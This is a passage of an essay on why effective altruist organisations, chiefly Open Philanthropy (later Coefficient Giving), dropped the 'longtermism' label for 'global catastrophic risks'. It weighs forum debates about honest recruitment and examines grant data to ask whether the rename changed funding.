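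MATS had about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. An AI safety programme can evidently attract plenty of people without asking them to study moral philosophy, although nobody knows how many of the applicants had already encountered effective altruism. It is even harder to tell how people enter biosecurity, because Bergal's table does not separate it from AI.

### What a narrower message could lose

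OllieBase, a forum user, replied to Zabel by imagining that effective altruists had settled on a final message in the early 2010s. They might have stopped explaining their principles and told people only that some charities are extremely effective, so it is worth taking a well-paid job to donate. This message would have been true and persuasive, but the movement might then have taken much longer to notice the risks from new technology. OllieBase also remarked that few people like to contradict a funder in public. The friendly comments under the post may therefore understate disagreement.

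Zabel had partly anticipated this objection. She agreed that nobody knew which strategies were best, but doubted that effective altruists would stop finding "transformative tech soon" plausible. OllieBase accepted that priorities had not changed much recently. Zabel also wanted to keep the older route into the movement open, so that some people would still arrive with the habit of comparing causes. The objection would be much stronger against a movement that closed that route.

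Jelle Donders made a related point about individuals. People who join to work on existential risk will not necessarily move to something better, whereas those looking for the most useful thing to do will work on existential risk for as long as it looks like the top priority. Barnes had the same worry about steering people straight into careers focused on GCRs. Ryan Kidd's career, described in Bergal's collection, shows the willingness to change causes that Donders and Barnes want to preserve. Kidd, who directs MATS, went from climate activism to modelling nuclear winters to AI risk during a physics doctorate, and he ranks his university's effective altruism group first among his influences.

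But most fields do not need everyone to be this mobile. Zabel points out that people with no interest in effective altruism produce much of the value in global health and farm animal welfare. A virologist who improves the detection of new pathogens is just as useful if she would never consider leaving virology. The few people who decide where money goes have the greatest need to follow the evidence from one cause to another. David Nash, another commenter, likewise said that some people should work on comparing risks but that the specialised fields would eventually be much larger. He thought experienced professionals in particular are more interested in AI safety or biosecurity than in existential risk as a category.

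Donders also feared that a movement organised around one danger would become dogmatic, because its members would talk less with people who work on other problems. This seems a real risk, but a broad movement can also discourage frank argument. Zabel reports a claim by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, that people in a group with several causes find it socially awkward to insist that one cause matters much more than the rest.

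Nick Laing, who also commented on Zabel's post, doubted that fear would hold people for long. He observed that religions, the civil rights movement, capitalism and socialism all had rich philosophies behind them. He thought that people who hear that everyone might die will nod, but that very few will devote their lives to preventing it. One counterexample is a researcher who posts as Vanessa, who has made preventing an AI catastrophe her life's mission but is not a longtermist and is not sure that she is an effective altruist. Kaufman's story also suggests that friends and colleagues can help keep people committed, as Laing thought a philosophy would. A 2025 survey of former MATS fellows found most respondents working in AI safety, but it was voluntary and skewed towards people who had done well, and many had finished only recently. Laing suggested starting such a group without taking people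 from effective altruism and seeing how it did.

### Offering one reason and acting on another

Barnes's moral objection applies whichever message works. He thinks that, as a general rule, it is probably bad to sell people on something for one reason without telling them you want them to do it for another. Zabel also worried about honesty, but about the opposite approach. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism in general while expecting them to end up working on something much more specific. A commenter, JBentham, replied that it is also dicey to work out how to influence people with arguments we do not find the most compelling ourselves. Both are right, so whether either label is honest depends on what the speaker believes and what the listener will take the words to mean.

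A recruiter who gives a reason she doesn't believe is lying, however good her real reason is. For example, she might tell students that AI may well kill them and their families when she thinks it has almost no chance of killing anyone this century, and works on it only because even a tiny risk to a vast future seems important. Nanda, Alexander and Zabel were not doing this, since all three thought the danger was serious and possibly near.

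The forum user Arepo nevertheless thought all three had been misleading. If someone says she wants to stop you and everyone you love from dying, you will expect her to care about a nuclear war that kills 90% of people. In Arepo's view, the people who make this appeal mostly ignore such disasters and work only on those that would end humanity. They believe the reason they give, but they don't choose their projects by it. Arepo told Barnes that this earlier talk of existential risk was "substantially more dishonest" than the later talk of GCRs. He wanted recruiters either to start working on lesser catastrophes or to say plainly which causes they had in mind.

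This could matter a good deal to someone like Vanessa. She says a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad by her standards as extinction, because she, her children and everyone she knows would die in either case. If she joined an organisation because of that appeal, she might be dismayed to find that her colleagues considered extinction vastly worse.

Many longtermists believe that AI endangers people alive today, that this danger is reason enough to act, and that losing the future would be far worse. They can honestly lead with the reason their listener shares, as a doctor can tell a patient that quitting smoking will save money. How much more they need to disclose depends on what they claim. If they think the danger to living people alone makes the work worth doing, they can say only that. But if a recruiter tells a student that AI safety is the best use of her career,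 while privately believing that malaria prevention does more for people alive now, the claim depends on concern for future people. A student who does not share that concern would be giving up the better option by her own standards.

Barnes asked Vanessa whether impartial donors who put almost no credence in longtermism would do more good by giving to AI and GCRs than to animal welfare or global health. If not, he was confused about why they wouldn't give to those causes instead. Vanessa answered yes, and added that the case also holds for people who care mainly about their own group, since anything that kills most of humanity will probably kill most of that group. A recruiter who leaves out longtermism is hiding very little if she is right about the numbers, but may be hiding the deciding consideration if Barnes is right. Published estimates of what it costs to save a living person by reducing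 existential risk are far too imprecise to settle this, so a candid recruiter would mention that people disagree about it.

JBentham thought a good way to make such appeals was to be honest about your own views and make it clear that you are also speaking to people with different ones. This takes a sentence or two and would meet most of Barnes's objection, but the appeal loses some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

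Zabel's reply to Barnes puts her among those who accept both reasons. She wrote that people doing outreach were often already focused on GCRs or AI, and used less accurate terms only because they had inherited them. Later, as she came to expect advanced AI sooner, she favoured "GCR" over "longtermism" more strongly. Her draft predates FTX's collapse, but reputation was still one of her considerations. In the published version, she acknowledged that effective altruism has likeable ideas and success stories that make existential risk seem less weird, but answered that the "PR gap" between the two had shrunk and might be gone. Barnes's complaint, however, was about people who don't weigh reputation openly, and Zabel did so, alongside many other reasons.

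**The organisation contains people with either reason, so calling it longtermist would be inaccurate.** Vanessa, who does technical research on AI safety, objected to Barnes's phrase "PR concerns" because it implies that everyone doing the work is a longtermist and that the talk of catastrophe is for outsiders. She cares far more about herself and the people around her than about strangers, gives hypothetical future people some weight, and rejects utilitarianism as a moral philosophy. She expects more people like her to join, and would also hire talented people interested only in the mathematics.

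Some survey evidence supports her. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, from the technology company AE Studio, covers about 125 researchers who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 effective altruists who do other things. The effective altruists valued compassion significantly more, while the researchers leaned more towards liberty. Only about a quarter of the effective altruists agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, although they predicted that more than 40% would. Both groups were volunteers who had seen a notice on one of two forums. Leaving the AI researchers out of the effective altruist sample may also have lowered its support for longtermism. Even so, it would be hard to claim that everyone in either group believes in longtermism.

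Giving What We Can built its category for both longtermists and donors who give for the sake of living people, and Townsend candidly told Barnes that some recommendations in it might make sense only to a longtermist. Other donors would want to know which recommendations those are, but they can't identify them from the category's name.

The coalition reply is weaker for an organisation whose staff hold many views but whose budget follows one of them. According to a comment on *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?*, Open Philanthropy grantmaker Max Nadeau thinks longtermism clearly matters to how the organisation ranks its work on GCRs. A researcher with no interest in the distant future can take the funder's money in good conscience. But if she is choosing between a project on pandemics that kill millions and one on those that kill everybody, she has a practical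 reason to ask how much weight the funder gives to people who don't yet exist.

Some people mainly wanted an acknowledgement that the language had changed. Barnes found it disorienting that a community had promoted longtermism so hard and then all but disowned the word, with hardly anyone admitting it or explaining why. Nathan Young had made a similar point under Zabel's post five months earlier. He agreed with a weak form of longtermism and was grateful to those who had popularised it, but he thought many people had learned the word and misunderstood it, and that somebody should say this had been a mistake.

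Stephen Clare suggested to Barnes that funders could talk about "caring for future generations" instead. The phrase states the motive, so it would answer much of the complaint about honesty. Unlike "global catastrophic risks", it also gives people a reason to treat a catastrophe that ends humanity's future differently from one that humanity survives. Clare finds the phrase warm and likes its connections with indigenous worldviews and environmentalism. Zabel would probably see those connections as a drawback, since she objected that "longtermism" already reminded people of sustainability and far-off concerns. The phrase would also be a poor description of Vanessa's motive, since she mostly wants to stop the people she knows from dying.

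## Whether the rename changed what funders did

A longtermist and someone who worries mainly about their own generation would rank some grants differently. If Open Philanthropy moved from the first view to the second in 2023, the change should show up in its budgets, programmes or staffing. It has published a lot about all three since 2021, but much less about why it approved or rejected individual grants.

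### How a category can steer money

The rename could most directly change what a funder does by changing how it judges grants. When Karnofsky divided Open Philanthropy in 2021, he said the longtermist half judged a grant by roughly how far it made a good and very long-lasting future more likely. Global Health and Wellbeing judged a grant by how much it increased health or wellbeing worldwide, with health counted in units such as years of life. A stockpile of masks that would save a million people in a moderately bad pandemic would score very well on the health measure and perhaps hardly at all on the longtermist one. A funder that replaced the longtermist measure with one about people alive today would rank the same applications differently.

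A category also determines which grants compete with each other. Open Philanthropy first divides its money among worldviews, and its grantmakers then look for the best uses of each share. Suppose a funder sets aside $70 million for health and $30 million for the long-term future. The best project the longtermist team rejects might do more good than the weakest one the health team accepts, even as judged by someone who gives weight to both teams' measures. It still gets nothing, because the two projects are never compared. This division avoids committing all the money to one contested moral view, but moving a project to another category can determine whether it gets funded.

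The categories also shaped how Open Philanthropy organised its staff. In 2021 Karnofsky and Berger each took charge of the teams in one category, and a problem that no team is responsible for can go unaddressed for a long time. Lead poisoning is an example from the health side. Open Philanthropy had considered it since 2019, but at first left it to GiveWell, which was already making grants in the area. In March 2023, according to Berger, staff were about to start looking for someone to run a programme on lead and public health rules, but they waited until they knew how the organisation would divide its budget. He regards the delay as a mistake.

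Finally, students decide whether to apply to an open call based on its title, and outside donors may choose between funds by name.

*New Grantmaking Program* (Robinson, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy, which already had a programme supporting the effective altruism community "through the lens of longtermism", created a second one for the same community. The new programme had its own programme officer and at least $10 million for its first year, and would judge projects by their effect on health and wellbeing. The two programmes could share the cost of a grant that looked strong on both measures. One earlier recipient, Founders Pledge, encourages entrepreneurs to donate to charities in many areas, and Robinson explains that its effect on health and wellbeing charities alone justified the grant. If that effect had justified only 60% of the grant, and its effect on longtermist charities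 another 60%, each programme acting alone might have refused an organisation that was worth funding overall.

Categories matter at Open Philanthropy, but in 2022 it created a new programme, with a new measure, budget and employee. The 2023 rename may have changed much less.

### The funding review

The most important funding decision of this period began before the rename, when Open Philanthropy decided in the autumn of 2022 to reconsider how it divided funds between its two portfolios. Berger explained in May 2023, when one portfolio was still called "Longtermism", that a shortage of good opportunities had previously limited its spending. The field had since matured and could use more money, but a fall in the value of the donors' assets had made it harder to pay for everything.

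Berger reported in March 2024 that the review favoured giving more of the marginal money to global catastrophic risks, provided that staff could find good enough grants. He gave three reasons.

The donors' assets had fallen by about half during 2022, then recovered about half of the loss, which left them roughly 25% below their level at the end of 2021. A funder with less money has to be more selective, and Berger expected this to affect the health portfolio more than the catastrophic-risk portfolio, because many health grants have similar cost-effectiveness. For example, if sixty of a hundred possible health grants scored between 9 and 11 on some scale, and a hundred catastrophic-risk grants were spread evenly between 0 and 100, raising the funding bar from 9 to 11 would eliminate sixty health grants but only about two catastrophic-risk grants.

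The next reason was the loss of the FTX Future Fund. Open Philanthropy had expected it to give away tens of billions of dollars in the same areas, "very wrongly, in hindsight". Its collapse cut the expected future funding for work on catastrophic risks by more than half. Where Open Philanthropy has no clear data, it assumes that returns are logarithmic:

total benefit = k × ln(F), so the benefit of the next dollar = k / F

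Here F is all the money the field will get and k is a constant for that field. If a field expects $20 billion and then learns it will get only $10 billion, the value of the next dollar doubles, from k/20 billion to k/10 billion. Donors fund the best projects first, so when a large donor leaves, better projects are left for everyone else.

This is a rule of thumb, and it compares a field only with its own past. If a dollar spent on AI safety used to do a tenth as much good as one spent on malaria, it would now do a fifth as much, and malaria would still be the better choice. Much of the money that "disappeared" had also only been forecast. To that extent, Open Philanthropy had underestimated the value of its own grants before the collapse and was now correcting the mistake.

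Berger's third reason was AI. Its risks had become a common topic in the news, but other philanthropists were still giving little to reduce them. Governments were passing laws and founding safety institutes, so useful policy work seemed more feasible. Berger also expected more from the technology than he had before.

After the review, Open Philanthropy decided to keep the higher bar for catastrophic-risk grants that it had set after FTX failed, while aiming to roughly double its spending over the next few years. Under the logarithmic rule, it could do both only if the field was growing. A funder that stops when the next dollar's benefit falls to its bar will want the field's total funding to equal k divided by the bar. If the bar doubles, the desired total halves, which would cancel most of the extra spending that seemed necessary without FTX. Berger does not say how far the bar for catastrophic-risk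 grants rose. With the bar held at its new level, the desired total can grow only if k grows, and Berger was counting on roughly that. He estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, which would double it in about 21 months, though he saw early signs of a slowdown.

All of these reasons would have applied equally if the portfolio had kept its old name. None of them concerns how much future people count, and Berger does not mention the new name as a consideration. If growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move money elsewhere, and it had not decided which.

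### What happened to the money

Berger's review of 2023 describes that year's expansion as "more about staffing than funding" and says that grants for catastrophic risks hadn't increased much yet. Grants in that area had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of programme staff had only doubled, so each employee was responsible for about three and a half times as much money. A hiring round announced in autumn 2023 was expected to add ten to fifteen people.

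Later figures come from Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The reviews and the letter give totals for 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2025 but don't split each year's total between the portfolios, so the last column of the table relies on partial evidence.

| Year | Total | To GiveWell's recommendations | Catastrophic-risk side |
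|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $400 million | $300 million allocated | Longtermist areas received about 30% of all funding through 2022 |
| 2022 | Over $650 million | $350 million allocated | More than seven times the 2019 level |
| 2023 | Over $750 million | Reduced to a planned $100 million a year | Little increase |
| 2024 | Around $650 million (inferred) | $87 million | $46 million for technical AI safety |
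| 2025 | Over $1 billion | – | $157 million for technical AI safety |
| 2026 | – | $1 billion committed | AI giving might not rise dramatically |

The 2024 total is inferred from the letter's statement that giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, to over $1 billion. The 30% is a cumulative share, so multiplying it by the 2022 total would not give a reliable figure for that year.

Catastrophic-risk grants grew fastest before the rename. They rose sevenfold in three years, nearly doubling each year, while the plan afterwards was to double them once over several years. Total giving also ended up close to what Open Philanthropy had intended. Early in 2022, it planned to double its giving that year and triple it by 2025, to about $1.2 billion. It missed the first target when the stock market fell and dropped the second, but still gave over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from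 other donors.

Funding for technical AI safety (research on how to make AI systems safe) did grow very quickly, but only two years after the rename. Coefficient Giving explains that more capable models had made safety experiments more useful, and that the field now lacked money and people more than promising ideas. It also changed how it approved these grants so that the team could move faster. Berger had already called the 2024 spending too slow, and blamed the difficulty of hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier grants. Technical AI safety's $111 million increase was at most about a third of the total increase in 2025, so most of the growth was in other areas.

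The rename does not seem to explain why Open Philanthropy reduced its funding for GiveWell. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to allocate $500 million in 2022, but allocated $350 million and then settled on $100 million a year. It wanted to spend more on its own health and animal welfare programmes, where it expected higher returns, and GiveWell had become good at finding other donors. GiveWell reports that it already expected roughly $300 million over three years in April 2023, when the other portfolio was still called "Longtermism", although it had expected more a couple of years earlier.

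Coefficient Giving has since sharply reversed the reduction. In December 2025 it committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, then raised this to $1 billion. It calls this a one-off surge, made because it expects much more philanthropic money to come. By comparison, all of GiveWell's grants in 2025 totaled $418 million, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Barnes had asked why anyone would keep giving to global health if work on AI also did more for living people. A funder that fully accepted that AI work did more for them would be unlikely to make such a large commitment to GiveWell.

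Outside estimates are less reliable, but they cover more funders. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a forum post, combines the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and two other grantmakers, adds summary figures for animal charities, and adjusts for inflation. One reader used it to compare 2024 with 2022 and found that longtermist grants had fallen by 13%, global health grants by 9% and animal welfare grants by 23%. On these figures, funding did not shift from health to catastrophic risks in 2024, the first full year after the rename.

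Funding may have shifted later. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) puts the share of money going to catastrophic risks at about 30%, up from about 20% in 2024. The estimate is "a rough look" made with the help of an AI model, and because it includes everything GiveWell moves, it doesn't show how Coefficient Giving divides its own funds.

The databases have serious gaps. Open Philanthropy publishes some grants late and others never, and another reader of the forum post thought that up to half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks might still be missing. The public database also leaves out most money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, as Berger warns. Its category names don't reliably show what a programme was called when a grant was made. One listing gives "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building" as the focus area of a grant listed among others dated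 2021 and 2022, before the programme had that name. Older grants seem to have been relabelled, so a search for "longtermist" grants would not show when funders dropped the term.

### Whether the measure changed

The published standard did change. The capacity-building team now writes about catastrophes that could endanger billions of people, whereas Karnofsky wrote about a long-lasting, positive future. Grantmakers who took the new wording literally would give more weight to disasters that most people would survive. They would probably fund work on nuclear war, food supplies after a catastrophe, or geomagnetic storms, which Open Philanthropy considered in 2015.

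The programmes show no such move. Biosecurity work still focuses on the worst cases. Coefficient Giving describes its biosecurity head, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, as devoted to reducing risks from "worst-case pandemics", including those from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. His plan combines protective equipment, buildings that resist the spread of pathogens, systems that can detect unknown pathogens, and rapid development of medical defences. This agenda suits a longtermist well, but someone who counted only people alive today might also choose it, because a pandemic that bad would kill many of them.

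A breakdown in the spreadsheet behind *Historical EA funding data* supports the same conclusion. Open Philanthropy's funding for AI had risen, while its funding for other catastrophic risks was about the same as over the previous five years or so. One reader found this hard to reconcile with cuts at organisations working on those other risks. ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after disasters such as nuclear winter, had downsized drastically, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which has used the label since 2011, had also shrunk. The breakdown covers only Open Philanthropy, so other donors may have caused these cuts. Still, if the new name had reflected new interest in catastrophes short of extinction, these organisations should have been among the first to benefit.

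Many of the recipients also stayed the same. Berger listed Redwood Research among the AI grants of 2022, and Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient Giving still funds it. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, appears among the longtermist community grants of 2022 and in the capacity-building work of 2024. Open Philanthropy supported research on far-UVC light, which may stop pathogens spreading through the air, in 2022 and asked for information about it in 2023. Funders seldom drop a good grantee over a change of wording, so this is weaker evidence than the absence of new areas. It does show that the funder did not drop all the projects it had chosen for longtermist reasons.

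The clearest sign that staff had not narrowed their thinking to fit the new label is their interest in a subject they could not fund. By 2024 they were interested in exploring research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration, a question that falls outside most definitions of a global catastrophe.

### Whether grants met new competitors

Shulman and others had argued that work on AI and pandemics is worth funding for the sake of people already alive. If Open Philanthropy had taken this as its main reason, it could have ranked these grants against grants for malaria nets. That would have been a real change, and one can roughly estimate what it would have required.

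Berger put the health portfolio's bar at about $50 per extra year of healthy life, about twice as strict as before because assets had fallen. If the average person has 40 years left, a grant that prevents early deaths must save a life for no more than $2,000, so $1 billion must save 500,000 people in expectation. With 8 billion people alive, $1 billion spent on reducing extinction risk would have to lower that risk by about 0.006 percentage points to meet the same bar. Linch's proposed target of 0.01 points for $1 billion would pass, but nobody knows whether real projects achieve it.

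Berger says only that the bar for catastrophic risks was higher than before. So the two sides kept separate standards after the rename, which continued to protect longtermist grants from direct comparison with bednets. In 2026 Coefficient Giving still wrote of "zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". It tries to make the last dollar do equal good within each cause area, but only "sometimes" across them.

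Other donors are probably changing how grants compete for money more than the label did. In 2024, funders other than Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed. Berger wrote that it was becoming less accurate to see the organisation as a single funder making top-down decisions, because each partner had its own causes and limits. If a donor gives only to reduce lead poisoning, Open Philanthropy can't spend that money on AI safety instead.

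### Programmes and teams

The list of programmes barely changed on the catastrophic-risk side.

| | May 2023, as "Longtermism" | March 2024, as "Global Catastrophic Risks" | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Community or capacity building | Yes, for effective altruism with a longtermist focus | Yes, renamed | Yes |
| Forecasting | No | No | Yes |

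No programme moved from one portfolio to the other. The three focus areas that Open Philanthropy launched in 2023 were global health research and development, public health policy, and innovation policy, all in the health and wellbeing portfolio. It added forecasting in 2024, partly because, as Berger explained, there were few other ways to tell whether work on catastrophic risks is succeeding. That had been just as much of a problem for longtermists.

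Management changed more than the programmes did. Karnofsky left, and Howie Lempel filled in as interim head. Emily Oehlsen, who had been running Global Health and Wellbeing, then took over biosecurity in mid-2024 and AI in March 2025. By 2026 she oversaw the catastrophic-risk work and Otis Reid led the health side. The boundary Karnofsky drew in 2021 remained, but Oehlsen and Berger had both run the health side before coming to the catastrophic-risk side.

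This may matter more than the name. Berger admits in his 2026 letter that he at first doubted AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. People with that background might ask for more evidence before approving a speculative grant. But they also oversaw the tripling of technical AI safety funding in 2025, so any extra caution did not keep the budget down.

Several staff members who had worked on the broadest questions about AI, including Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, left Coefficient Giving in 2025. Coefficient Giving said it regretted losing them, was glad that such work was now being done at organisations such as Forethought, and was considering rebuilding a research team to inform its AI grants. Its account suggests that the departures may not confirm Barnes's worry that funders would neglect research on priorities once they spoke only of catastrophes.

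### Applicants and other donors

A portfolio's new name can attract different applicants only if they see it, and most applicants deal with something more specific, such as a call for proposals. The calls Open Philanthropy opened in 2024 and early 2025 covered AI governance, technical AI safety, and building capacity to deal with transformative AI, as well as programmes and events on global catastrophic risks. The technical call helped produce more than 200 grants. Machine-learning researchers could answer it without thinking about longtermism, but they could already do that in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's "longtermist side" ran a call for work on aligning deep learning systems.

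The open calls for students were different because they had explicitly asked for people who wanted to improve the long-term future. If the new label changed the mix of applicants anywhere, it was probably there. Showing this would require records of who applied before and after the rename and what they believed.

Outside donors have provided a larger share of the money since the rename, rising from about 15% in 2024 to around a fifth in 2025. But the largest early success was a $104 million fund against lead poisoning, which is unrelated to either label. By late 2024, staff working on catastrophic risks were advising more than twenty other philanthropists and had helped move tens of millions of dollars in a year. Some of these donors may have found "catastrophic risk" easier to support than "longtermism", but they may equally have been responding to news about AI.

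The new name could also attract little money in 2023, because nearly all of the organisation's funding came from Moskovitz and Tuna, who had helped found it and hardly needed a label to know what they were funding. Names should matter more now that Coefficient Giving invites outside donors to choose among its funds.

### The AI programme's new name

In October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed one of those programmes from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI". This time, it directly discussed what the programme meant to fund. It said that the vast majority of grants would still aim to prevent catastrophes, but that some promising opportunities might lie in helping people realise the benefits of AI, and the old name suggested too narrow a scope. It also wanted to correct the impression that it opposed AI or technology in general.

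The announcement made clear that Open Philanthropy still thought it "scarily plausible" that humans could lose control of AI and go extinct, and that it still wanted the same kinds of safeguards. But it was potentially interested in work on "better futures", the subject of Forethought's essays on improving the long-term future beyond mere survival.

Barnes had feared that talk of catastrophes would crowd out work on how good the future will be, but two years later the largest programme under the GCR heading was making room for it. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that such work could be described as reducing the risk that humanity misses the best outcomes, but found a broader name clearer. So far, the broader name reflects only intentions for the portfolio. Risk reduction was to remain the core of the programme, and only later grants can show how much "better futures" work it pays for.

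The 2023 footnote on the portfolio's name, by contrast, announced no grants that the old name would have obscured.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

A year earlier, in 2024, Moskovitz and Tuna had changed what they would fund without renaming anything. Good Ventures announced that it was leaving a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, expand into new ones in the near term. These made up less than 10% of any one focus area and less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, or under $40 million a year if the 2023 total is a guide.

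Good Ventures said that rapid growth had stretched it too thin. Each new cause took time and energy from its leaders, who wanted to focus on work they felt more "bought in" to. It said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and acknowledged that it was very likely leaving important opportunities unfunded.

The announcement did not list the areas. People in the affected fields named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds. Open Philanthropy confirmed that its staff had hoped to explore digital minds. In the forum discussion, Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of a cause he had long considered without being convinced. He preferred that a donor who felt strongly about it take over, and he was tired of having to defend grants he did not feel committed to.

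The 2023 switch to the GCR label probably does not explain the 2024 decision not to fund work on digital minds. That decision also excluded work on shrimp and wild animals, which belonged to the health and wellbeing side, whose name had not changed. In October 2025, while the GCR label was still in use, Good Ventures became open again to funding work on digital minds, along with a wider range of work on the distant future and on AI policy that appeals to conservatives.

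In March 2024, Berger said that Moskovitz and Tuna were becoming more involved, and that some decisions staff would once have made alone would now reflect their views. Open Philanthropy recommends grants but does not control the couple's money. This limits how much any category can affect where the money goes, since a project can fit the portfolio, meet the funding standard and still lack a donor.

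### Longview and Giving What We Can

There is less to test in the two smaller cases. Longview's fund kept its purpose and grantmakers when it dropped "Longtermism" from its name. The main change was that Longview took over the fund's communications from Giving What We Can.

Giving What We Can designed its new category to leave room for recommendations that make sense only to a longtermist. It still lists existential risk as a main cause, so there is no sign that it has since ruled out such recommendations. It is harder to tell whether it has made any, because a recommended charity that works on AI or pandemics will usually make sense to longtermists and other donors alike.

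Speaking for himself, however, Townsend of Giving What We Can told Barnes that he too had noticed a wider move away from longtermism. He found it disappointing and said it had real implications for what people prioritise. He was in a good position to notice such a move, but he did not name a grant that had been decided differently.

### When the name, the money and AI change together

Between the start of 2022 and early 2024, the assets available to Open Philanthropy halved and then partly recovered, and the FTX Future Fund, a large funder of the same work, collapsed. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy changed its chief executive and renamed a portfolio, and AI became a subject for heads of government. A simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the rename from the effects of the other changes, because no one can observe what Open Philanthropy would have done under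 the old label.

Comparing biosecurity with AI partly separates the effect of the rename from that of progress in AI. The rename and the collapse of FTX, whose Future Fund had supported both fields, affected both programmes, but progress in AI mostly affected the AI programme. If the new name had drawn money towards catastrophic risks in general, both programmes should have grown. The available breakdown shows growth in AI and little elsewhere, which suggests that progress in AI caused the growth. The comparison is imperfect because the data are incomplete and AI may also make biological attacks easier. A shortage of staff or good projects could also have limited biosecurity's growth even when money was available.

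The rename and a rise in AI spending could also share a cause, which would make the rename look more influential than it was. Berger writes that he began each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that he now sees continued fast progress as the default. That belief would give a chief executive reason both to stop calling AI a long-term issue and to spend more on it.

Open Philanthropy did not abandon the projects it had chosen as a longtermist funder, and it didn't need the new label to expand them, since most of the growth came before the rename. The label may still have had an effect, most likely on close decisions within a programme, such as whether to fund a vaccine for a likely pandemic or a shelter for an unlikely one. Published grant lists can't rule this out because they omit the options that were rejected.

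Measuring the rename's effect would require the scores that grantmakers gave to projects near the funding bar before and after 2023, including those they rejected, and the reasons they recorded. Coefficient Giving could publish something like this when it revisits the division of money between the two portfolios, which Berger in 2024 expected to do before the end of 2026.
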